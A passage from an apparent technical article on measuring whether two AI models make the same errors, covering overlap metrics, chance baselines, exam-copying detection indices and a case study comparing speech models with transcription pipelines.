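| CAPA with hard choices | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
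| Same wrong answer, given at least one wrong | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Pair W has a higher CAPA than pair X, although W's systems usually give different answers when both are wrong. They fail on so many of the same items that this outweighs the pair's lower conditional error overlap.

### Reading kappa and overlap together

When kappa and overlap are both high, the systems agree on most items and usually give the same answer even when both are wrong. Billa found this for the speech model Ultravox and a transcription pipeline built on the same language model. On the AG News stories, their overlap was 0.96 and their Cohen's kappa was 0.93. Accuracy alone can't explain that kappa, because two systems with Ultravox's 83% accuracy and independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.60 on four equally common labels. These figures suggest that the two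 systems have much in common, although items with a tempting wrong answer and a faulty answer key can also raise both kappa and overlap.

The meaning of a high kappa with a low overlap depends on which kappa the researcher used. If it is Cohen's kappa on all answers, the systems may just be accurate, like the independent pair with a kappa of 0.87. If it is error consistency, as for pair W, the systems fail on the same items but give different wrong answers. Difficult or incomplete questions are an obvious explanation for the second pattern.

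This second pattern can still have a cause within the systems. If two models lack the same knowledge and guess at random, they will fail on the same questions while their overlap stays at chance level. Overlap detects causes that push both systems towards a particular wrong answer, but it can miss causes that only keep them from finding the right one.

A low kappa with a high overlap suggests a narrower connection. Pair V has the 40 joint errors we would expect if its systems failed independently, yet their wrong answers nearly always match. This could come from a few trap questions, a few mistakes in the answer key, or a misconception that affects only one topic. Reading the 40 questions is the best way to find out which.

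The same pattern can arise when one system is much more accurate than the other. In the earlier example with accuracies of 95% and 60%, error consistency can't exceed 0.15, but overlap can still be 1. A small model and a large one trained on similar data could show this pattern, because the large model avoids most of the small one's errors and repeats the rest. Low error consistency therefore doesn't show that the models are unrelated.

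If both figures are near chance, there is no sign of a connection on that test. But if there are only a few joint errors, the overlap is too imprecise to rule one out.

### Reporting one number or several

A combined number is convenient for simple decisions, such as ranking candidate models for checking a first model's answers. A candidate can score well by failing on different items from the first model or by giving different wrong answers when both are wrong.

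The combined measure also uses more data. For pair V, it uses the 360 items that at least one system gets wrong, while overlap uses 40. This matters for accurate models because Tieman and Markou compute chance-corrected overlap only for pairs with at least 30 questions that both models got wrong at least once, and accurate pairs may not have that many on a short test.

The main argument for reporting the parts separately is that very different pairs can have the same combined number. Pairs X and W both have 0.30, but the systems in X fail together less often and nearly always give the same wrong answer when they do, while those in W fail together most of the time and usually give different wrong answers. Someone looking for a shared misconception would want to investigate pair X first.

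Reporting joint failure and overlap separately can also show where an effect comes from, which the combined measure alone cannot. Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write differently share fewer wrong answers, measuring the difference by how poorly their texts compress together. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found that this difference had an average correlation of −0.22 with the chance-corrected combined measure, −0.20 with joint failure and −0.14 with overlap. Models that write differently therefore fail together less often, and also give the same wrong answer less often when they do.

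On balance, reporting error Jaccard and overlap separately is better for explaining errors than reporting only their product. Readers can calculate the product from the two values, but they can't recover the two values from the product.

Kostikova and colleagues report both parts in their study of German parliamentary debates. The last column below is the product of their two figures.

| Models | Error Jaccard | Overlap | Same wrong label, given at least one wrong |
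|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and Qwen-2.5 | 0.638 | 0.493 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5 | 0.609 | 0.453 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120B | 0.573 | 0.461 | 0.26 |

The combined figure is about 19% higher for the first pair than for the last because error Jaccard is 11% higher and overlap is 7% higher.

Kostikova and colleagues conclude that the models' errors are too similar for a simple vote to correct many of them. The two measures relate to different parts of that problem. A majority vote among the three models was wrong on 1,112 statements. All three models were wrong on 743 of these, so no rule for choosing among their labels could have helped. A high error Jaccard makes such cases more common. On the other 369, one model was right and two were wrong. If those two gave the same wrong label, they outvoted the correct one. If they gave different labels, the vote was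 tied, and the result depended on how the researchers had weighted the models. Overlap affects how often each of these two outcomes occurs.

We need a baseline to judge how unusual these figures are. If each model were wrong on half the statements, independent errors would give an error Jaccard of 0.33. For overlap, the uniform chance level is 0.33 with the study's four broad labels and 0.11 with its ten narrower ones. The observed values are above chance in both cases.

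Some of the joint errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous speeches. The human annotators' agreement on the broad labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.62 for the first batch of statements and 0.47 for the second, which contained older texts. When people disagree this much, two models can give the same defensible label and both be marked wrong, which raises both error Jaccard and overlap.

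## From identical mistakes to a shared cause

The inference from a high overlap to a common cause has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two systems that fail for unrelated reasons give matching wrong answers at the chance level.
2. These two systems match much more often than that.
3. Something therefore makes both systems favour the same wrong answers.

Small samples and faulty answer keys can undermine the second premise. The first premise depends on the chance model. If the model treats all wrong answers to a question as equally likely, tempting distractors make the premise false. An item-level baseline makes the premise more likely to hold, but a high overlap then shows only that the two systems have more in common than the systems used for the baseline.

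Even if both premises hold, the argument doesn't identify the common cause. It could be a shared component, but it could also be a badly worded question or a shared tendency to pick the same answer letter. Telling these apart takes other evidence. Investigators of exam cheating faced the same problem decades earlier.

### The same ratio in exam halls

A student who copies from another will copy wrong answers as well as right ones. In 1993, Harpp and Hogan proposed dividing two students' identical wrong answers ("exact errors in common") by their joint errors ("errors in common"). Their index is therefore the same as overlap. In Thompson's example in *Harpp and Hogan (1993) Response Similarity Index*, two students each get ten items wrong. Five of those items are the same for both students, and they choose the same distractor on four of the five, so the index is 0.80.

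Harpp and Hogan suggested flagging pairs above 0.75. They chose this value using seating plans, which showed that pairs above it had almost always sat next to each other and pairs below it had not. Thompson recommends a much higher value, such as 0.95, and warns that false positives are likely, especially on short tests. For example, with three equally popular distractors, two unconnected students with five joint errors would match on at least four of them about 4.5% of the time. A class of 100 students has 4,950 pairs, so if every pair had five joint errors, more than 200 would reach 0.80 by chance.

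Bellezza and Bellezza (1989) had already proposed a test that takes the number of joint errors into account. If n is the number of joint errors, m is the number of matches and P is the probability that two independent students match on a joint error, then

probability of at least m matches = sum from i = m to n of [n! ÷ (i! (n − i)!)] × Pⁱ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Their example is a pair with 18 matches in 20 joint errors. The result depends heavily on P, as the table shows.

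| How wrong answers are distributed | P | Probability of at least 18 matches in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over three distractors | 0.33 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.46 | 1 in 19,000 |
| About 89% on one distractor | 0.80 | 1 in 5 |

The second row uses an example from Assessment Systems' *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)*, in which half the class answers correctly and 30%, 15% and 5% choose the three distractors. So the same 18 matches can be either almost conclusive evidence of a connection or quite ordinary.

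The number of comparisons also matters. The company's software flags pairs with a probability below 0.001. A class of 400 has 79,800 pairs, so this threshold could flag up to about 80 of them even if nobody had copied. Assessment Systems suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. It also reports a critical review by Frary, who objected that the test ignores matching correct answers, students' overall scores and how attractive particular wrong options are.

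### Why the 1996 index counts differences

Harpp, Hogan and Jennings revised the index in 1996. As Thompson, in *Harpp, Hogan, & Jennings*, explains, the new version divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of items on which the students' answers differ. In the notation used earlier for the five outcomes, this is

1996 index = s ÷ (a + b + d)

The new denominator suits copying detection because a student who copies most of a paper will seldom give a different answer from the source. The 1993 index leaves out items that only one student gets right, although many such items are evidence against copying. The invented pair V has an overlap of 0.90, but its systems give different answers on 324 of 1,000 items, so its 1996 index is only 36 ÷ 324 = 0.11.

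In *How wrong answers point to wrongdoing*, Benton describes two imaginary students who give identical wrong answers to 20 questions and different answers to ten others. Both students are wrong on three of those ten. Their 1996 index is 2.0, above the suggested cut-off of 1.0, and their overlap is 20 ÷ 23 = 0.87.

The 1996 index ranks pairs in the same order as Tieman and Markou's main measure does before that measure is corrected for chance. If the uncorrected measure is r, the index is r ÷ (1 − r), so an index cut-off of 1.0 corresponds to r = 0.5.

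The index can flag pairs of students who couldn't have copied from each other. Nelson (2006), in *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams*, applied it to an exam that more than 3,000 students took at many venues. Of nearly five million pairs, 40 reached the cut-off, but only two of those took the exam at the same venue. The students in one of these two pairs, which had an index of 7.5, sat next to each other and had the same surname.

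Strong students can reach the cut-off with few shared errors because their answers differ on few questions. One flagged pair answered 49 and 54 of the 60 questions correctly. They made six identical errors and gave different answers to five questions. Nelson concluded that the index was not a reliable way to identify suspects.

### Separating copying from studying together

Students accused of copying often reply that they studied together. This is a plausible explanation, since two friends may learn the same mistake from the same notes.

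Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, tested this defence against seating plans. His method estimates the probability of a match on each question from the two students' scores, the question's difficulty and the popularity of each wrong option. He applied it to about 40 classes, and all but one of the flagged pairs had sat next to each other. The students in the remaining pair had written the exam in different rooms. Many students study together without sitting together, so if studying together caused the matches, the method should have flagged many more pairs who sat apart.

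This argument has a gap, because the friends who study together most closely may also choose adjacent seats. Levitt and Lin (2015), in *Catching Cheating Students*, closed this gap with an experiment in a university science course with 242 students. On a 50-question midterm, pairs of students who sat side by side shared an average of 1.1 more identical wrong answers than other pairs, who shared about 2.3.

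For the final exam, the students again chose their seats, but after the researchers recorded these choices, the students moved to randomly assigned seats. Friends who had studied together still had the same preparation but could no longer easily copy from each other. Pairs who had chosen adjacent seats shared only 0.1 more identical wrong answers than other pairs. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so it excludes an effect as large as the one on the midterm, even though the final's 80 questions left more room for shared errors.

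Students who ended up side by side on the final had no significant excess of shared errors either. The final also had four supervisors instead of one, and two versions with the questions in different orders, so the experiment can't show which precaution stopped the copying. The evidence against studying together as the cause doesn't depend on which one it was, because it comes from the seats that students had chosen. In a survey the following year, Levitt and Lin found no unusual number of shared answers among students who said they had studied together.

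The experiment was informative because it removed the suspected cause and left the main alternative in place. Comparisons of AI models often don't do this. Two models from one company may share a component, training data and a testing procedure, much like friends who both study and sit together, and any of these could explain a high overlap in their errors. Replacing the component while keeping the data and questions the same would be like moving the students.

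### How many errors a common cause explains

A simple mixture model turns overlap into an estimate of how many joint errors have a common cause. Suppose that a common cause accounts for a share f of the joint errors and always makes the two systems give the same wrong answer. The remaining joint errors match at the chance level. Then

overlap = f + (1 − f) × chance level

Solving for f gives the formula for rescaled overlap. For pair X, with an overlap of 0.90 and a chance level of one third, f is 0.85. The common cause accounts for 85 of the 100 joint errors, and 5 of the other 15 match by chance, which gives the 90 observed matches.

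The estimate applies only to joint errors. Pair V also has an f of 0.85, which means that a common cause explains 34 of its 40 joint errors. Each of its systems makes 200 errors in total, so the common cause explains about 17% of either system's errors.

The model also relies on three assumptions that can easily fail. The first is that the common cause always produces a match. Suppose the cause affects every joint error but leads each system to choose one particular distractor only 80% of the time, and each of the other two 10% of the time. The systems then match 66% of the time, and the formula gives f = 0.49, although the true share is 1.

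The second assumption is that we know the chance level. If tempting distractors make two unconnected systems match 60% of the time, a researcher who uses one third as the chance level will estimate f as 0.40 when the true value is zero.

The third assumption is that the errors without a common cause have the same chance level as the whole set of joint errors. Suppose 50 of 100 joint errors are on trap questions, where unconnected systems match 90% of the time, and 50 are on ordinary questions, where they match a third of the time. A common cause accounts for 30 of the errors on ordinary questions and none of those on trap questions. The overlap is about 0.82 and the average chance level is 0.62, so the formula gives f = 0.52, although the true share is 0.30. The estimate is too high because most of the errors without a common cause are on trap questions, where chance matches are common.

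In practice, f is best treated as a summary of how far the overlap exceeds a stated baseline. It can be read as a literal share of the errors only if separate evidence supports all three assumptions.

### Tempting and well-known distractors

The shared cause may be the question itself. Benton describes how Harpp, after finding a suspicious pair of students, checked whether most other students had chosen the same wrong answers, since a badly written question could have misled the whole class. An item-level baseline makes the same check possible for AI models.

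Another check is to ask the question without answer options. If both systems still give the same wrong answer, the distractor can't have suggested it. The question's wording could still have caused the error, so rephrasing the question is also worthwhile.

Models may choose some distractors because those distractors are famous. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested 22 open models on questions from four datasets. They kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied the distractors' popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

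On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, the researchers made all three wrong options more popular than the correct answer. The average correlation between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option was then −0.86. The design produces much of this correlation, because any wrong choice was also a more popular one.

Changes in accuracy are better evidence, but they are mixed. When better-known distractors replaced randomly chosen ones, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 7.4 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini, but barely changed for Llama 3 8B (44.9% to 45.5%) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (31.2% to 31.1%). Better-known distractors therefore seem to mislead some models, but not all.

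In another version of the test, the correct option was "None of the above", and the distractors were one well-known name and two obscure ones. The models chose the well-known name 34% of the time, the correct option 11% of the time, and each obscure name 27.5% of the time on average. If two independent systems had these preferences on every question, their overlap would be 0.34, barely above one third. The preference for a well-known name may be much stronger on particular questions, but a general preference of this size can't explain a high overlap.

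Abdallah and colleagues' design would suit a study of overlap, although they did not set out to measure it. If two systems give the same wrong answers because both favour famous names, their overlap should fall when obscure distractors replace the famous ones.

### Habits tied to the position of an answer

Two models can also give the same answer because they favour the same position in the list of options. Ding examined this in the shuffling experiment with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Each letter was the correct answer to 12 of the 48 GPQA questions. Each model answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The experiment also showed that both models avoid option D.

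If a model's answer depends only on content, its most common answer should stay the same when the options are reordered. It stayed the same on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy, judged by the most common answer, fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1, although the confidence intervals for GPT-4.1-mini overlap. Some of the instability may come from random sampling, because two answers with similar support can swap ranks between runs. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to treat a match on one fixed order as evidence of a shared belief about the content.

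A better comparison would shuffle the options separately for each system and match the answers by content. In the earlier example, two models that chose A for 90% of their guesses had an overlap of 0.87. With separate shuffles, A would often hold different content for each model, and their overlap would fall to one third. A shared misconception would still produce overlap, because both systems would favor the same wrong content wherever it appeared.

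The testing procedure can create similar patterns. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* examined whether a model, run repeatedly, tended to get groups of questions right or wrong together. It detected no pattern in 12 runs with independent random draws, but it found patterns in all three runs where every question in a pass had the same random seed (the number that determines the random draws) or the same worked examples. Llama 3 8B, for instance, copied the answer letters of the examples.

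That study looked at right and wrong answers within one model, but the same mechanism could produce matching wrong answers in two models given the same examples. Giving the two models different examples and different random seeds would test for this.

### Similar ability

Models of similar ability may choose the same wrong answer even if they have nothing else in common. A more advanced student's error, for example, may reflect partial knowledge that a beginner lacks. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions from 14 benchmarks.

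They started from the nominal response model, a statistical model developed for human exams. It gives each test taker an ability θ and gives each option o on a question two numbers. The first, u_o, describes how the option's attraction changes with ability, and the second, v_o, describes its attraction at average ability. Then

probability of choosing option o = exp(u_o θ + v_o) ÷ sum over all options of exp(u θ + v)

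A distractor with a low u attracts mainly weak models, while one with a higher u may attract models nearly good enough to find the right answer. Fei and colleagues added terms for how sharply a language model's probabilities favour one option, which positions it prefers, and how it guesses on questions too hard for it. On answers withheld from the fitting, their version predicted the chosen option 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the best standard nominal response model.

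The researchers could estimate a model's ability from its wrong answers alone. The ranking based only on the distractors each model had chosen had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on all its answers. Which distractor a model chooses must therefore depend strongly on its ability.

This can distort an item-level baseline that mixes strong and weak models. Suppose weak models that miss a question choose distractor 1 in 80% of cases and each of the other two in 10%, while strong models that miss it choose distractor 2 in 80% of cases and each of the other two in 10%. When two independent strong models both miss the question, they give the same wrong answer 66% of the time. If half the wrong answers in the baseline come from each group, the chance level is only about 42%. The rescaled overlap is then also about 0.42, even though the two models have only their ability level in common.

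The remedy is to estimate the chance level from models of similar ability, or from the fitted response model. Wesolowsky made a similar suggestion for exams, using separate distractor shares for each quarter of the class. A single ability score may not be enough, since two models with the same average can be strong in different subjects. Adjusting for ability can also remove part of the effect of a real common cause if the models are equally able because they learned from the same data.

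### Shared training data

Training data is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training collections often contain factual errors, which models may reproduce. Later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. Two models trained on the same false claim could therefore learn the same wrong answer, but later training may have corrected it in one of them.

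Showing that a particular match arose this way is harder. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about writing systems from four language models and found that the models erred in similar directions. The paper argues that this pattern must come from what their training material has in common, because a quirk of one model's design would not appear in all four.

Similar errors in four different designs are good evidence that the cause isn't a quirk of any one design. They are weaker evidence that the cause is shared training data, because all four models were also tested with the same questions and reference answers. A stronger test would be to train two versions of a model, one with the suspected false claims and one without, and measure how much each version's errors overlap with those of a third model trained on the claims.

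Models with a shared history tend to be more similar. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models through their tokens, the words and parts of words they process. The average corrected similarity was 0.349 for models trained on identical data, 0.276 for models from the same lineage and 0.166 for unrelated models. But models trained on identical data often share a developer and a design too, and similar token use doesn't necessarily lead to identical wrong answers.

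### Shared components and copied outputs

A shared component can have a very strong effect. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of 0.97 between Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which handles text and images, and Llama 3.1 70B, the text-only model it was built on. Because one model was built on the other, the shared component is a convincing explanation. But this doesn't separate the effect of the component from the effect of the training data, since a model that reuses a component also keeps what that component learned.

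*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reports a similar effect from near-duplicates. After the researcher removed most of the influence of letter preferences, 24 models still showed a weak pattern of shared failures. The pattern disappeared when he dropped one model from each of two closely related pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B.

Replacing the shared component in one system directly tests whether it causes the matching errors. If it does, overlap should fall after the replacement and remain high when both systems keep the component. Billa's speech experiments use matched components in this way.

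Models can also become similar without sharing a component through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested whether students inherit a teacher's fingerprint, a set of distinctive responses that can identify the model. Each training set had 1,000 examples, drawn in varying proportions from GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, and Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions.

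A student trained on no GSM8K examples gave none of the distinctive responses to 100 GSM8K test questions. A student trained on 50 examples gave 57, and one trained on 800 gave 93. No student gave any on Alpaca questions. The students thus acquired the fingerprint only for the kind of question on which the teacher had it, and only after training on some of the teacher's answers to such questions.

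*TokenPrint* found a broader effect of the same kind. Distillation moved a Llama-based student 0.10 closer to its teacher on the similarity scale, although the two models shared no weights (the numbers a model learns during training).

A fingerprint isn't necessarily a mistake, so neither result shows how much distillation raises overlap. But they suggest a test, which is to train two students from the same starting model and give only one of them the teacher's answers on a topic. If distillation causes the shared errors, that student should have a higher overlap with the teacher on that topic than the other student.

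### Whether matching errors reflect similar internal workings

If two systems make the same errors because they process information in similar ways, their internal activity should be similar too. Xu and colleagues compared misclassification agreement, their chance-corrected form of overlap, with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. CKA is high if images that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

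They used 17 test sets: 14 sets of altered images, one set of difficult natural images and two sets of videos. On each set, they calculated the rank correlation between misclassification agreement and CKA across pairs of models. A value of 1 means both measures rank the pairs in the same order. The table gives six of the results, with error consistency for comparison.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Misclassification agreement and CKA | Error consistency and CKA |
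|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 98.1% | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Images with random noise | 45.8% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Difficult natural images | 14.6% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Kitchen videos (Epic Kitchen) | 42.6% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Images in altered artistic styles | 43.1% | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Cooking videos (MPII-Cooking) | 51.1% | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The median correlation over all 17 sets was 0.62, so matching errors are usually some evidence of internal similarity. The very low value for colour images is understandable, because that set has about 1,000 images and two models with 98.1% accuracy can have at most about 19 joint errors. Xu and colleagues warn that error measures may be unreliable when systems are nearly perfect.

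However, error consistency had a higher correlation with CKA than misclassification agreement did on 13 of the 17 sets, with a median of 0.70. In these experiments, taking account of which wrong answer each model gave did not generally improve the prediction of internal similarity. It did help in some cases, such as the difficult natural images, where both CKA and misclassification agreement showed that a network called Inception differed from other networks of its type, but error consistency largely did not.

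These correlations compare one pair of models with another, so they don't show how much internal similarity a given overlap implies. CKA doesn't identify a cause either, since two networks may have similar internal activity because they share a design, were trained on the same images, or reached the same solution independently.

### Why a low overlap can hide a shared fault

Systems with a shared fault can have an overlap at the chance level, as can two models that lack the same knowledge and guess. Suppose two voice assistants use the same transcription program, which leaves out a person's name, and each assistant guesses the missing name at random. The program causes every joint error, but the mixture model gives f = 0.

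Models that start from the same mistake can also reach different answers because of errors in later steps. Suppose two models make the same false assumption in a physics problem, and each then independently makes an arithmetic slip 30% of the time. If the slips lead to different numbers, the final answers match only when neither model slips, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Ding saw a similar scatter on AIME, where a model's wrong answers to a problem were often spread across several numbers.

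Even identical systems can give different wrong answers when their answers are sampled at random. Suppose two copies of one model always miss a question and choose its three distractors with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If each copy answers once, their answers match only 38% of the time. Over many runs, the most common wrong answer would usually be the same for both, and comparing the full distributions of answers would show the similarity more directly.

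A shared source may also produce too few errors for anyone to detect it. Thompson notes that the 1996 exam index has little power when a student copies from someone very able. If that person's answers are all correct, there are no wrong answers to match, and Wesolowsky points out that no purely statistical method could detect the copying.

Researchers can often inspect the steps an AI system takes before its final answer. Comparing the two assistants' transcripts would reveal the missing name. Another test would be to replace the transcription program in one assistant, which should reduce the number of joint errors even if the overlap on those that remain does not change.

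## A controlled test: speech models and transcription pipelines

Billa tested whether a shared component causes identical errors by comparing pairs of systems that share the component with pairs that do not. The systems all answer questions about recorded speech. Some are cascades, which transcribe the recording with a speech recogniser and then pass the text to a language model. Others are speech models, which take the audio directly and contain a language model, called the backbone. A speech model could in principle use tone of voice, emphasis and other information that a transcript leaves out. Billa wanted to know whether current speech models do this or behave like cascades.

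### Why the two might make the same errors

The prediction depends on whether the transcript contains everything needed to answer. Billa expresses this with the acoustic surplus of a task, where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer:

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A surplus of zero means that someone with the transcript gains nothing from hearing the recording. The surplus is roughly zero for naming the topic of a news story, but not for detecting sarcasm. It also depends on the recogniser, because a poor transcript may lose a word needed for the task.

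Billa's cascade equivalence hypothesis is that when the surplus is close to zero, a speech model will behave like a cascade with the same backbone. The two should agree on most items, and when both are wrong, they should give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

The prediction about errors needs a further assumption, because a transcript that contains enough information for the right answer doesn't determine which wrong answer a system will give. We should expect identical errors only if the speech model turns the audio into something like text and its backbone then treats this as it would treat a transcript. A high overlap is evidence that this happens, while a low overlap would be evidence against it but would not show that the speech model had used the speaker's voice.

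### The matched design

Billa tested four speech models: Ultravox v0.6, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of the first three, Billa built a matched cascade, which combined OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 with the language model Billa took to be the speech model's backbone, such as Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox. Gemini has no matched cascade because Google does not offer its backbone separately.

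Another cascade combined the same recogniser with a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing Ultravox with both cascades shows the effect of changing only the backbone. A fifth cascade used Qwen2.5-7B with a smaller recogniser, Whisper-small, to show the effect of changing only the recogniser.

The test used six tasks. Four should require only the transcript: TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions), AG News (four news topics), SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning with five options). For each of these, Billa had six synthetic voices read 1,000 texts. The other two tasks depend partly on tone and use clips from television shows. MELD has 2,610 utterances from *Friends* labelled with one of seven emotions, and MUStARD has 690 clips labelled sarcastic or not.

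Only AG News, CommonsenseQA and MELD are suitable for measuring overlap, because SST-2 and MUStARD have just two classes and TriviaQA's answers are free-form.

### How often the wrong answers matched

Ultravox and its matched cascade gave the same wrong answer on most of their joint errors in all three tasks:

| Task | Possible answers | Cohen's kappa on all answers | Overlap | Uniform chance level |
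|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| MELD | 7 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Phi-4-Multimodal agreed less with its own matched cascade, with a kappa of 0.85 on AG News and only 0.23 on MELD.

McNemar's test found no significant difference in accuracy between Ultravox and its matched cascade on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.29 after correction for the number of tests). Billa calls the two systems statistically indistinguishable, but on this task that is true only of their accuracy. If the answers are spread evenly over the five options, their kappa of 0.78 means they gave different answers to about 18% of the questions. On the same assumption, the two Qwen2.5 cascades, which differ only in the size of Whisper, gave different answers to only about 3% (kappa = 0.96).

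### Errors that followed a correct transcription

Ultravox and the cascade might give the same wrong answer because both misrecognized the same word. Billa checked the transcripts behind their joint errors on AG News and found that 81% of these errors occurred despite a correct transcription. Since 96% of the joint errors were identical, at least 77% were identical errors on correctly transcribed inputs. Misrecognized words therefore can't explain most of the identical errors on this task.

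Billa concludes that these failures come entirely from the reasoning of the shared language model. That goes further than the evidence, because a correct transcript doesn't rule out a problem with the test item. In one of Billa's examples, both systems labelled the headline "Cisco & Microsoft Partner for CRM" as Business, while the answer key has Sci/Tech. A person could easily choose Business too. In another example, a story about iTunes selling a charity single, both systems again chose Business.

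The 81% would also be more informative alongside the share of all the stories that had correct transcripts. If that share were also about 81%, transcription mistakes would have had no visible effect on whether the systems failed together. If it were 99%, they would have had a large effect, even though most joint errors occurred without them.

Mishearing matters more on tasks where a single word can decide the answer. On SST-2, where losing a "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript. In a CommonsenseQA question about a mountie on a subway, "mountie" became "Amante". This removed the clue that pointed to Canada, and both systems answered New York City instead of Toronto.

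### Why another cascade is a better baseline

Billa's charts compare overlap with the uniform chance level, 1/(k − 1). This baseline is too low for AG News, because any news classifier may confuse technology with business. It may also be too low for MELD. Suppose two unrelated systems default to "neutral" when the words give no hint of emotion, so that "neutral" makes up 60% of each system's errors and the rest are spread evenly over the five other wrong labels. Their wrong answers would match about 39% of the time, compared with the uniform baseline of 17%.

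The cascade with the Qwen2.5 backbone is a better baseline. It is tested on the same recordings and ambiguous headlines as the matched cascade and uses the same recogniser, so its overlap with Ultravox includes matches caused by any of these. If the matched cascade overlaps more with Ultravox than this baseline does, the shared backbone is the most likely reason.

The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose, hypothetically, that Ultravox had an overlap of 0.90 with the Qwen2.5 cascade on AG News. The matched cascade's overlap of 0.96 would then close 60% of the remaining distance to 1. Rescaled against the uniform chance level instead, the same 0.96 becomes 0.94. The 0.94 measures everything that makes the two systems' errors alike, while the 60% measures only what the shared backbone adds.

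Billa reports that matched pairs had consistently higher overlap than mismatched pairs. This is the study's best evidence that the backbone is a common cause, stronger than the comparison with 1/(k − 1). Ultravox's kappa also rose when the matched cascade replaced the Qwen2.5 one, from 0.65 to 0.78 on CommonsenseQA, from 0.40 to 0.52 on MELD and from 0.25 to 0.55 on MUStARD.

Part of the rise in kappa on CommonsenseQA may come from accuracy. The Qwen2.5 cascade scored 79.3% and Ultravox 70.5%, so their answers had to differ on at least 8.8% of the questions, and their kappa could not exceed about 0.89. The items that both systems got wrong also differ between the two Ultravox-cascade pairs, so it would be better to compare the pairs' overlap only on items that all three systems got wrong.

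The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of a shared backbone's factual errors from those of its response biases. Two systems built on Llama 3.1 8B share both, including any preference for a particular answer letter. Shuffling the CommonsenseQA options separately for each system would show how much of the overlap comes from such a preference.

### Text inside the speech models

Billa also looked inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio for signs that they transcribe speech internally. One method was the logit lens. A language model converts the activity of its final layer into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. Billa measured the share of the resulting tokens that appeared in the true transcript.

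In Ultravox, this share rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 34% at layer 31. Where the true transcript had "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the text was more fragmented and mixed several languages.

Common words such as "the" could account for some of these matches. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) controls for this by comparing each spoken word with 20 other words that are about equally common. It tests other speech models, which were trained on sequences mixing speech and text but never on transcription. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, the spoken word was among the ten most likely tokens at some layer for 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural speech. The rates for the comparison words were much lower.

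Sternberg and colleagues also varied the training of their own model. When it started from a trained text model and learned from mixed sequences, the spoken word was recoverable 49% of the time. The rate was 4% without the mixed sequences and 2% without the trained text model. Internal text therefore seems to depend on both the text model and how developers connect speech to it.

These results show only that text is present inside the models. A speech model could contain a good internal transcript and still make different mistakes from a cascade. Sternberg and colleagues did not compare their models' errors with those of cascades.

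### Giving the internal text to a second copy of the backbone

Billa's next test is more relevant to whether the errors have a common cause. Billa gave a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B the text that the logit lens produced from Ultravox's layer 31, along with the same question. If Ultravox works like a cascade, this copy should give the same answers as Ultravox. The table compares the copy with the ordinary matched cascade, which reads Whisper's transcript.

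| Task | Kappa with Ultravox, Whisper's transcript | Kappa with Ultravox, internal text | Accuracy, internal text | Accuracy, Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.933 | 0.943 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| SST-2 | 0.737 | 0.141 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.800 | 0.253 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| MELD | 0.556 | 0.154 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

On AG News, the internal text was enough to reproduce nearly all of Ultravox's answers. But a few words such as "football" or "stocks" can identify a topic, so another language model might have reproduced them equally well from the same text. Billa could check this by giving the text to Qwen2.5-7B. If the shared backbone matters, Qwen's wrong answers should match Ultravox's less often than Llama's do.

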